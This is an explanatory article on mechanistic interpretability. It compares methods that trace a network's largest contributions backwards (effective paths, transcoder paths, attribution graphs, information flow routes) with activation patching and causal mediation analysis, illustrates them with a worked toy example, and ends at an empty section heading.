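# When tracing the largest contributions through a neural network finds its causal pathways, and when it does not

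## What does it mean to trace a network's largest contributions backwards?

Backward tracing is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. The analyst starts at the output, keeps the internal values that contributed most to it, and does the same for each of those values until reaching the input. The result is a small pathway through a very large computation. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and researchers apply it mostly to language models. The pathway is chosen by the size of the contributions, so finding out whether it also explains why the network produced this output and not another requires experiments that change part of the network and measure the effect on the output.

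A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

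A component's contribution is the amount it adds to a later value or to the output on a given input. In the simplest case, it equals the component's activation times its outgoing weight, so a neuron with activation 5 and weight −2 contributes −10. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) found both positive and negative contributions in an image classifier, so a strongly active unit can lower the score of the class the network predicts.

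### The transformer as a running sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each position in the text by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two kinds of component change these vectors in every layer. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, then uses those weights to add up transformed versions of the tokens' vectors. A feed-forward block (or multi-layer perceptron, MLP) works on one position at a time, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix.

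Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the heads within a layer work in parallel and add their outputs separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers it equals

h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the embedding, the vector with which a token enters the model, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block in layer k. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Leaving aside constant bias terms, its final vector at any position is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs.

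One more matrix turns the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. Since this matrix step is linear, each logit splits into the same 157 terms, each the direct contribution of one component. The split is not quite exact, because the model normalises the vector before applying the matrix, which rescales it by a factor that depends on all the terms together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of treating that factor as a constant for a fixed input.

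The 157 terms also depend on one another. The input to a head in layer 8 is the sum of everything that came before it, so a component in layer 2 can affect the logit directly, through its own term, and indirectly, by changing what the head in layer 8 adds.

### Nodes, edges, paths and circuits

Researchers draw the network as a graph to keep track of these indirect routes. Each node is a component, which can be a neuron, an attention head, a feed-forward block, or a feature that a separate method has extracted from the activations. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one is used to compute the other. A path is a chain of edges from the network's input to its output.

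Elhage and colleagues write a small transformer without feed-forward blocks as a product with one factor per layer, then multiply it out into a sum with one term per path. A single-layer model has one path through each attention head and a direct path from the embedding to the logits. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

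A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a task, whose scores are averaged over a dataset of prompts, from circuits for a single prompt. The two are easy to confuse because their diagrams look alike, but a component that matters on one prompt may matter little on average.

The number of paths through a network grows quickly with depth. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, work with a plain network of 784 inputs and 12 layers of 128 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. A computer can score all of its roughly 280,000 edges in moments, but it has 784 × 128¹² paths to a single output, about 10²⁸, which is too many to list and rank.

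### The greedy loop

Greedy top-contribution tracing gets around the number of paths by deciding one step at a time:

1. Choose a target, usually the logit of the token that the model predicted, and place it in the kept set.
2. Score every node that has an edge into the target by how much it contributes there.
3. Keep the nodes that score above a threshold, or the k highest, along with their edges. Drop the others.
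4. Treat each newly kept node as a target and return to step 2. Stop on reaching the input.

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) gives this loop in a few lines of pseudocode, with one threshold for all steps. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, uses both selection rules. It first includes every source whose effect on the target exceeds a threshold, then repeatedly expands the k highest-scoring features not yet expanded. Tracing methods differ mostly in how they compute the score.

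The loop is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the option that looks best at each step and does not go back. Its decisions are local because step 2 compares nodes by what they add to the next kept node, which may be far from the output. Once the loop drops a node, it never scores the nodes that feed into it, unless they also feed a node it keeps.

The main advantage of tracing contributions backwards is speed. On one standard task, Ferrando and Voita extracted their graph in about 5 seconds, while a method that tests edges by intervening on them took 8 minutes. Tracing is faster because it uses only a single ordinary run of the model. That run shows how the parts added up on that input, but not what the output would have been if one of them had been different.

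### Patching and ablation

In activation patching, the analyst copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The analyst runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component, such as the feed-forward block in layer 5, with its saved value. The model then recomputes all later components. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry this information.

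The second prompt is a counterfactual input. It differs from the first in a chosen respect, which determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so patching between them cannot reveal the components that handle English or the relation "is in". Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out the components that represent the language, but not those that represent the landmark.

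The direction of copying also matters. Copying a component's value from the original prompt into a run on the altered one tests whether that component is enough to bring the original behaviour back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scales the result of this test so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Copying from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the behaviour can survive without the component's normal value. The two tests can disagree if, for example, a later component C needs both A and B. Restoring A alone then doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone breaks it, so A shows up only in the second test. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the results are reversed if C needs just one of the two, since restoring A alone is then enough and corrupting it alone changes nothing.

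Ablation means replacing a component's value to see what changes, and the replacement is hard to choose. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary for a trained network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later components may rely on an earlier component's average value as a constant, so that zeroing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the task. Zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments.

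Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this deletes the information that varies across the set and preserves what is constant, which lets a researcher study one language task without breaking the model's general handling of grammar. The reference set therefore has to vary in the information the researcher wants to remove. If every sentence in it repeats a name, the average still contains the information that a name repeats.

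The third option is the component's value on a counterfactual input. Using this value is often called resample ablation, and it amounts to activation patching from the altered prompt into the original. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of choosing between "is" and "are". Swapping in values from "The keys" during a run on "The key" finds components that are sensitive to grammatical number and very little else. This method is the most targeted of the three, but it misses components that the task needs if they behave identically on both inputs.

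These choices can change a result considerably. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept one set of components in a transformer (the circuit), replaced everything else, and measured how well the circuit still made the prediction. Switching the replacement between zero, mean and resampled values changed the score by thirty points, but by only seven when the circuit itself was removed instead. Zero gave the best score in the first test because most of what the model adds at a position pushes against the predicted token, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes those contributions too. This advantage has nothing to do with the quality of the circuit.

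### The indirect object identification task

Researchers have tested many of these methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this task because a short procedure solves it: collect the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

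For a counterfactual, they used the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar the same but repeats no name, so no single answer stands out. They worked backwards from the logits with a form of patching and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. IOI remains a common test case, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists it among four widely studied tasks.

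On this task, tracing by contribution can also pick out different heads than comparing inputs does. When Ferrando and Voita traced IOI sentences by contribution, they recovered most of the heads in the known circuit, along with several outside it that appeared in nearly every trace. Those extra heads dropped out when the researchers subtracted the traces for sentences with three different names. The heads contributed to the prediction of "Mary", but they contributed about as much when there was no repeated name to detect.

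### An example network

A network small enough to work out on paper has the same feature, along with two others that cause trouble for tracing. Its output is

y = m1 + m2 + m3 + m4, with m4 = max(a, b)

The input feeds m1, m2, m3, a and b, so there are five paths: one through each of m1, m2 and m3, and two through m4, by way of a or b. The components take these values on an input x and on a counterfactual input:

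| Component | Value on x | Value on the counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | 10 | 10 |
| m2 | 4 | 0 |
| m3 | −4 | 0 |
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 0 |
| m4 = max(a, b) | 3 | 0 |
| y | 13 | 10 |

Here m1 is constant, adding 10 on either input. On x, m2 and m3 contribute 4 and −4, which cancel. Because m4 takes the larger of a and b, the two are redundant, and m4 would still be 3 on x if either one alone fell to 0.

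The contributions to y on x have absolute sizes of 10 for m1, 4 each for m2 and m3, and 3 for m4. The division of m4's contribution between a and b is a matter of convention, because a maximum does not split into shares the way a sum does. A greedy trace that keeps one node per step returns the path through m1, which supplies 10 of the 13 units of output. A trace that keeps three nodes per step adds m2 and m3 but drops m4, and it never scores a or b.

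The output on x is 3 higher than the output on the counterfactual input. The largest contribution, from m1, is the same on both inputs. The contribution from m2 is 4 higher on x, which is more than the whole difference, and the contribution from m3 is 4 lower. The contribution from m4 is exactly 3 higher, though either a or b alone would have been enough to produce that increase. Which of these components drives the difference in output?

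## How do existing methods decide which contributions to keep?

Every method that works backwards through a network needs a score for each contribution and a rule for how many of the highest scores to keep, and both affect the pathway it finds. In the example network, m1, m2, m3 and m4 contribute 10, 4, −4 and 3 to an output of 13. Ranking them by signed value puts m3 last, while ranking them by absolute value ties it with m2.

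The rule then sets how many of the ranked nodes to keep. A top-k rule keeps the same number whatever their scores. A threshold rule keeps every node above a fixed score, which may be one node or a hundred. A cumulative-share rule keeps the highest-scoring nodes until their scores add up to a chosen fraction of the total, so it keeps fewer nodes when a few supply most of the total.

### Effective paths in image classifiers

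*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) selects contributions by their cumulative share to detect adversarial images, which are pictures with small alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The method traces an "effective path" starting at the neuron for the predicted class. Each input to that neuron contributes its activation times the connecting weight, and the method keeps the smallest set of inputs whose contributions add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's value. It then repeats the selection for each input it kept, continuing down to the image. The path consists of everything kept at any step.

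The method ranks contributions by signed value, so the smallest set always consists of the largest positive contributions. With θ = 0.5, the value used for the paper's main figures, the set has to reach 6.5 in the example network, and m1 does so alone. Raising θ to 1 adds only m2, because 10 + 4 is more than the full output of 13. No setting adds m4, even though it contributes 3, because m3's −4 has lowered the total the set has to reach.

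An effective path only records whether each connection is in or out, which makes it easy to merge the paths of many images. The merged path for a whole training set covered 13.8% of the connections in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, and 41.7% in the much larger Inception-v4. For LeNet, nearly all the connections in a normal test image's path were also in the merged path of its predicted class. The paths of adversarial images more often included connections outside it. This difference is enough to detect adversarial images, even if the paths don't contain whatever caused the prediction. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as soon as they began deactivating parts of the path, so the path includes connections that the network needs, though it may leave out others.

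### Why pruning can select dead neurons

Another way to find a small pathway is to ignore contributions and search for a small group of neurons that gives the same output as the full network. This is called the pruning objective. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that the search can select dead neurons, meaning neurons whose activation on the image was zero.

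Suppose a neuron is dead because another neuron sends it a strong negative signal. Removing the second neuron lets the first one switch on, and its new output may support the original prediction. The search can then keep the revived neuron, because it only compares final outputs. The resulting pathway reproduces the original prediction by a route that the full network never used on that image.

Khakzar and colleagues showed this with an algorithm designed to fail. It repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring neuron that is still active, so dead neurons stay in the network and can become active. They ran it on VGG-16, an image classifier, with 1,000 images, and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of those had been dead in the original network. An existing method, distillation-guided routing, had the same problem to a lesser degree. It attaches an adjustable gate to each neuron and trains the gates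 to preserve the output while closing as many as possible. Even when every gate started fully open, about 8% of the neurons it selected had been dead.

An alternative method scores each neuron by its contribution to the final output. One version multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes, and takes the absolute value. This estimates how much the output would change if the neuron's activation fell to zero. Another version, which takes more computation, adds up the gradient over 50 steps as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and keeps the sign. In both versions a dead neuron scores zero, so it cannot enter the pathway ahead of a neuron with a positive score.

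These scores are all in units of the output, so neurons from different layers can be compared. Khakzar and colleagues ranked every neuron in a single list and kept the top k, without working backwards layer by layer. To see what a pathway responds to, they restricted the network to that pathway and generated images that maximised its output. When they kept 2% of the neurons for a picture of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most of those chosen by pruning produced images closer to noise.

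This solves the problem of revived neurons, but it assumes that a neuron with zero activation played no part in the output. That assumption is reasonable if zero only means that a feature is absent from the image, but less reasonable if the network depends on one component keeping another switched off, which happens in language models.

### Paths through transcoder features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a path of neurons hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced learned features instead. They trained transcoders, which are wide layers that reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input while keeping only a few units active at a time. Each unit is a feature with two vectors. Its encoder vector determines how strongly it activates on a given input,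 and its decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream, scaled by that activation. The contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position in the text is then

contribution(i, j) = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where z_i is the activation of i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of j. The dot product depends only on trained weights, so it describes the connection between the two features on any input, while z_i varies with the prompt. The result can be positive or negative. For contributions that travel between positions through an attention head, the method holds the attention weights at their values from the original run. It therefore captures what information the head moved, but not why the head attended to that position.

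The search keeps several candidate paths at once:

1. Start with one path, which contains only the target feature.
2. For each current path, score every earlier feature, attention head and token embedding that could extend it, and keep the N highest.
3. Pool the extended paths and keep the N highest overall.
4. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The score in step 2 measures how much the new node adds to the original target along that path. A node that contributes a lot to the next node therefore ranks low if the rest of the path passes on little of that contribution. The search is still greedy, because a path that falls out of the top N never returns. It also tends to drop strong negative contributions, because it keeps the highest signed scores. Once the search ends, a second algorithm merges the paths into a graph, adding up each node's scores over all the distinct paths that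 begin there. The influence-patterns method, developed for an earlier language model, also builds paths greedily.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method on random features in GPT-2 small. They tried to infer what each feature responds to from its paths, without reading the text. The paths for one feature led back to a semicolon at the current position and to a surname, a year and an opening bracket before it. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside parenthetical citations, and the passages that activated it most strongly confirmed this. The largest contributions were a good guide here, but the paper reports only a few such cases.

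They also traced the greater-than task, in which a model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. On one prompt, the strongest paths ran through features in the feed-forward block of layer 10 and back through one attention head in layer 9, in line with a circuit other researchers had found by patching. For a set of 100 prompts, however, they ranked the layer-10 features by how much their activation varied from prompt to prompt. A component like m1, which has the same value on every input, would come last in this ranking even if its contribution were large. A high rank also did not guarantee that a feature helped. When they kept only the highest-ranked features and ablated the rest, performance dropped sharply once the kept set included the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all the possible years about equally.

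### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing*. Each of their transcoder features reads from one layer but can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward blocks with these features and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the model's real activations. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. This makes the interactions between features linear, so the total input to each feature is the sum of the edges leading into it, apart from constant terms. The signed weight of each edge is again the source feature's activation times the strength of the connection. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens.

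In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which pass through features for producing a word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph does not explain.

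Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so they prune it:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. For each node, divide the incoming weights by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. For each node, multiply the shares along every route to the output, and add up the results for all the routes. This is the node's influence.
4. Keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence.
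5. Score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it leads into, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total.

A matrix calculation does step 3 without listing the routes. If the matrix A contains the shares, A² contains the totals for all two-step routes, A³ those for all three-step routes, and so on. Their sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a finite number of nonzero terms because the graph has no loops. Where there are several likely output tokens, the method weights a node's influence on each by the probability of that token.

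Unlike the greedy loop, this method scores the whole graph before dropping anything. A node that adds little to any single later node can still rank highly if it reaches the output by many routes. Computing the whole graph takes too long for long prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues instead use a greedy procedure that repeatedly expands the k most influential nodes found so far.

Taking absolute values lets the ranking include components with negative contributions, which the effective path leaves out, but it can overstate the importance of a node whose effects cancel. In the example network, m2 and m3 each receive 4/21 of the influence on the output, or about 0.19. If both depended on one earlier node that supplied their values of 4 and −4, that node would have an influence of 8/21 even though its net effect on the output was zero.

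Ameisen and colleagues checked the ranking by ablating each feature separately on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. This is good evidence for adding up a feature's routes to the output, but it doesn't show how features behave as a group, since each ablation removed only one.

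They chose the 80% and 98% thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable. Pruning at these levels typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. *DifFRACT* uses the same values for image-generating models, although it never prunes the error terms, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses them for language models with up to 14 billion parameters. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a model knows, also adds up influence over all routes and applies a cumulative threshold.

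Hanna and Ameisen's study also shows that the features that decide between two outputs can carry little of the total influence. They gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The graphs contained features for the planned word. Ablating these features made the correct article less likely in the "an" cases, but only a modest share of the total influence passed through them. Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the rest passes through features that raise the scores of "a" and "an" together.

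One way to remove that shared part is to trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to explain mistakes. The method takes the first wrong token in a model's answer, finds an alternative that would have led towards a correct answer, and traces the difference between their logits back through the model. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. However, both logits come from the same input, so a component that always favours the wrong token stays in the graph even if nothing in the prompt triggered it. The method handles inputs of more than 10,000 tokens by tracing whole vectors instead of individual features, and it drops everything below a fixed threshold. The results were informative for some mistakes but not for others.

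*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed cut-off, removing every edge whose absolute weight is close to zero. This is simpler than ranking edges by influence, but it treats an edge into a feature that hardly affects the output the same as an equally large edge into the output itself.

All these graphs contain only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where this leaves out the main part of the explanation. A model they studied has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. To explain why the model answers when it should have declined, an analyst needs to know what switched off the "can't answer" features. Since these features are inactive, they do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known and unknown names and looking for features active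 in at least one prompt of each pair.

### Information flow routes

To find information flow routes, Ferrando and Voita treat the model's vector at each position as a node, once after each attention block and once after each feed-forward block. A node after a feed-forward block has two incoming edges, one for what the block added and one for the vector that was already there. At an attention block, the added part splits into one piece for each head and each position the head reads from. The greedy loop starts at the final vector at the last position and keeps every edge whose importance exceeds a threshold τ.

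The importance of an edge depends on how close its vector comes to the sum it feeds into. If y = z_1 + … + z_m, then

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z_j, y) = proximity(z_j, y) / Σ_k proximity(z_k, y)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The formula compares each piece with the whole vector, not with the part of it that favours a particular token. An edge can therefore be important because it supplies information that has little to do with the prediction under study.

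In the example network the vectors are single numbers and y is 13. The distance from m1 to y is 3, so its proximity is 13 − 3 = 10. The proximity is 13 − 9 = 4 for m2 and 13 − 10 = 3 for m4. For m3 the distance is 17, which gives −4, and the formula replaces this with zero. Dividing by the total of 17 gives importances of about 0.59, 0.24, 0 and 0.18 for m1 through m4. A threshold of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, would keep m1 and m2 and drop m4. Ferrando and Voita used 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-2 small, which would also keep m4. Any positive threshold would drop m3, because its importance is zero.

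These are the scores that each method gives to the four components:

| Method | Rule | m1 | m2 | m3 | m4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective path | Cumulative share | 10 | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| Activation × gradient | Top-k | 10 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Transcoder paths | Top-k | 10 | 4 | −4 | 3 |
| Attribution graph | Cumulative share | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Information flow routes | Threshold | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.18 |

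All five put m1 first, although it has the same value on the counterfactual input. They disagree most about m3.

The proximity formula can also remove large positive terms. Suppose that three components contribute 30, −20 and 3, which again add up to 13. The distance from 30 to 13 is 17, which is more than 13, so the largest contribution gets a proximity of zero. The −20 also gets zero, so the smallest component receives all of the importance. Ferrando and Voita note that they ignore vectors too far from the sum, but this can remove both of a pair of large opposing terms from the trace.

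### How well the routes match known circuits

Ferrando and Voita counted how often each attention head appeared in their traces. On both the greater-than and IOI tasks, the heads that patching had identified were among the most frequent, along with many general-purpose ones. Subtracting the traces for the comparison sentences removed the general-purpose heads from the IOI result. It also showed that some heads in the known circuit, which attend to the previous token, were about as important on the comparison sentences as on the original ones.

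The method needs no comparison prompt, so the researchers could also apply it to ordinary text. They measured the importance of every head in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,000 sentences from the web, then on more specialised material. The most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on the web text. A component's average contribution over general text therefore poorly predicts whether it matters for a particular task.

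*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used information flow routes alongside patching to compare how models process English and Chinese. In a multilingual model, how often each head appeared in the traces correlated more strongly between the English and Chinese versions of the IOI task (0.72) than between the English IOI task and an unrelated English task (0.48). Patching led to the same conclusion. But Zhang and colleagues add that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components. Agreement with known heads is also weaker evidence than an ablation test, which other researchers have since applied to these routes.

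### The case against patching

Ferrando and Voita chose contributions over patching partly for speed. They compare 5 seconds for their method with 8 minutes for patching. The 8-minute figure comes from the paper on ACDC, an automated method that patches one edge after another. It is for a batch of 50 examples on one graphics processor, so the hundredfold difference is approximate.

Ferrando and Voita's main objection to patching is that someone has to write the comparison prompts, and the choice of prompts affects which components appear to matter. In the greater-than task, the earlier patching study compared years such as 1737 with 1701. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in their traces for both kinds of prompt. They argue that this is to be expected, since a war that began in 1701 cannot have ended in 1700, so the model still needs to find a larger number. When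 they used 1700 instead of 1701, the greater-than heads became less important. They conclude that patching is fragile and its results are partly subjective.

The dependence on prompts is real, but this experiment does not show that the patching result was wrong. A head can appear in the traces for both 1737 and 1701 while passing on different information in each, such as "above 37" in one and "above 01" in the other. The difference between its trace frequencies would then be near zero, but patching could still detect that the head matters because it replaces the information itself. The two methods disagree here at least partly because they measure different things.

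Sometimes no suitable comparison prompt exists. Zhang and colleagues studied how models produce past-tense verbs. In English they could compare "walk" with "walked", but they could not construct an equivalent pair in Chinese because Chinese verbs do not change form. The lack of a comparison prompt is a stronger reason to use a method that works on a single prompt.

Ferrando and Voita's last objection is that after an ablation, later components sometimes change their output and restore part of what was lost. This self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it was. A method that leaves the model's activations unchanged avoids this problem, but for the same reason it cannot show whether other components would take over if one were removed.

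## What makes a pathway causal and not merely large?

A component is a cause of the output if the output would have been different had the component been different. Measuring the size of the component's contribution does not test this. Causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and statistics, makes the causal claim precise. It splits the effect of changing an input into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not.

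### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates the idea with a trial of a programme that helps smokers quit. Suppose that quitting reduces both heart attacks and high blood pressure. To find how much of the benefit does not depend on blood pressure, we compare the heart attacks people would have if they went on smoking with those the same people would have if they quit but kept the blood pressure they would have had as smokers. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined this comparison in 1992 as the pure direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) called it the natural direct effect and defined a corresponding natural indirect effect.

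In a neural network, the two conditions are an input x and a counterfactual input x', and the mediator m can be any component. Let y(x, m(x')) be the output when the input is x but m has the value it takes on x'. Then

total effect = y(x) − y(x')

natural direct effect = y(x, m(x')) − y(x')

natural indirect effect = y(x', m(x)) − y(x')

total indirect effect = y(x) − y(x, m(x'))

The two indirect effects correspond to the two directions of activation patching. To measure the natural version, we copy m's value from x into the run on x', and to measure the total version, also from Robins and Greenland, we copy its value from x' into the run on x. Here, "indirect effect" alone means the total version, which the survey by Mueller and colleagues uses for neural networks. The direct effect covers every route that avoids m, including routes through other components, so it differs from a component's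 direct contribution to a logit.

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect, because y(x, m(x')) cancels in the sum. The natural direct and natural indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. Pearl describes a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The natural direct effect is zero, since the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin also does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the drug cures the patient, so the total effect comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

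Statisticians need strong assumptions to estimate these quantities for patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Researchers studying a network can instead rerun the same input and change whatever they like. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which a fixed rule computes each variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant, as activation patching does to a component.

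### Mediation analysis in language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For that prompt the ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" it was 31.5% to 2.4%, or about 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect of changing the word was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to its value for "man", and computed the ratio again.

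They also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. One of their search methods was greedy, adding at each step the head that most increased the joint effect of those already chosen. Backward tracing is also greedy, but it ranks candidates by their contributions in an ordinary run, while this search tests each candidate by changing it together with the heads already chosen.

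The individual effects added up to roughly the joint effect for heads, but not for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing each neuron separately summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. Part of the gap may come from the metric, a ratio of probabilities, because separate influences on the logits multiply that ratio. If ten neurons each multiplied it by 1.57, their individual effects would be 0.57 each and 5.7 in total, but together they would multiply it by 91, an effect of 90. Vig and colleagues report, though, that their results were robust to the choice of metric. Either way, single-neuron effects are a poor guide to the neurons' joint effect.

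### When a contribution equals an indirect effect

Suppose that the output is a weighted sum of mediators that do not affect one another:

y = w_1·m_1 + w_2·m_2 + … + c

The contribution of m_i on input x is w_i·m_i(x). Patching in its counterfactual value changes only that term, so

indirect effect of m_i = w_i·(m_i(x) − m_i(x'))

The two differ by w_i·m_i(x'), so they match only if the weight is zero or the mediator is zero on the counterfactual input. A contribution is therefore the effect of setting the component to zero. Backward tracing compares every component with zero, whatever the question.

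Zero is a sensible comparison value for some components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) considers zero ablation unprincipled in general but accepts it for units whose default value is zero, such as learned features that are inactive on most inputs. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to have this property. Each human-readable concept, such as "has pointed beak" for a bird classifier, has its own vector, and training pushes the vector's length to zero when the concept is absent. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks have no such default, and part of their output can be the same on every input.

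In the example network, m1 is the only one of the four main components that is not zero on the counterfactual input. Patching counterfactual values into the run on x, where the output is 13, gives these results:

| Patched component | Contribution to y on x | Output after patching | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| m2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| m3 | −4 | 17 | −4 |
| m4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
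| a alone | – | 13 | 0 |
| b alone | – | 13 | 0 |
| a and b together | – | 10 | 3 |

The effects of m1 to m4 add up to the total effect of 3. The largest contributor, m1, has no effect. The effect of m4 equals the total effect, but m4 is not the only cause, because m2 and m3 have larger effects in opposite directions that cancel out. Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation.

Linearity is what makes these four effects add up. The maximum inside m4 is not linear, so the results for a and b depend on the direction of patching, as in the cases that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. Making m4 the smaller of the two instead reverses the results:

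| Rule for m4 | a or b alone, in the run on x | a or b alone, in the counterfactual run | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of a and b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Smaller of a and b | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Attention heads behave somewhat like the smaller-of rule. A head multiplies an attention weight by the vector it moves, so it adds nothing if either is zero. Rountree and colleagues account for such interactions by writing the total effect as the sum of the direct effect, an indirect effect for each mediator, and a residual. With a and b as the mediators in the run on x, the residual is 3 for the larger-of rule, whose individual effects add up to 0, and −3 for the smaller-of rule, whose individual effects add up to 6.

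In a deep network, contributions and effects also differ because mediators affect one another. The measured effect of patching an early head includes the resulting changes in later components, which the head's direct contribution leaves out.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

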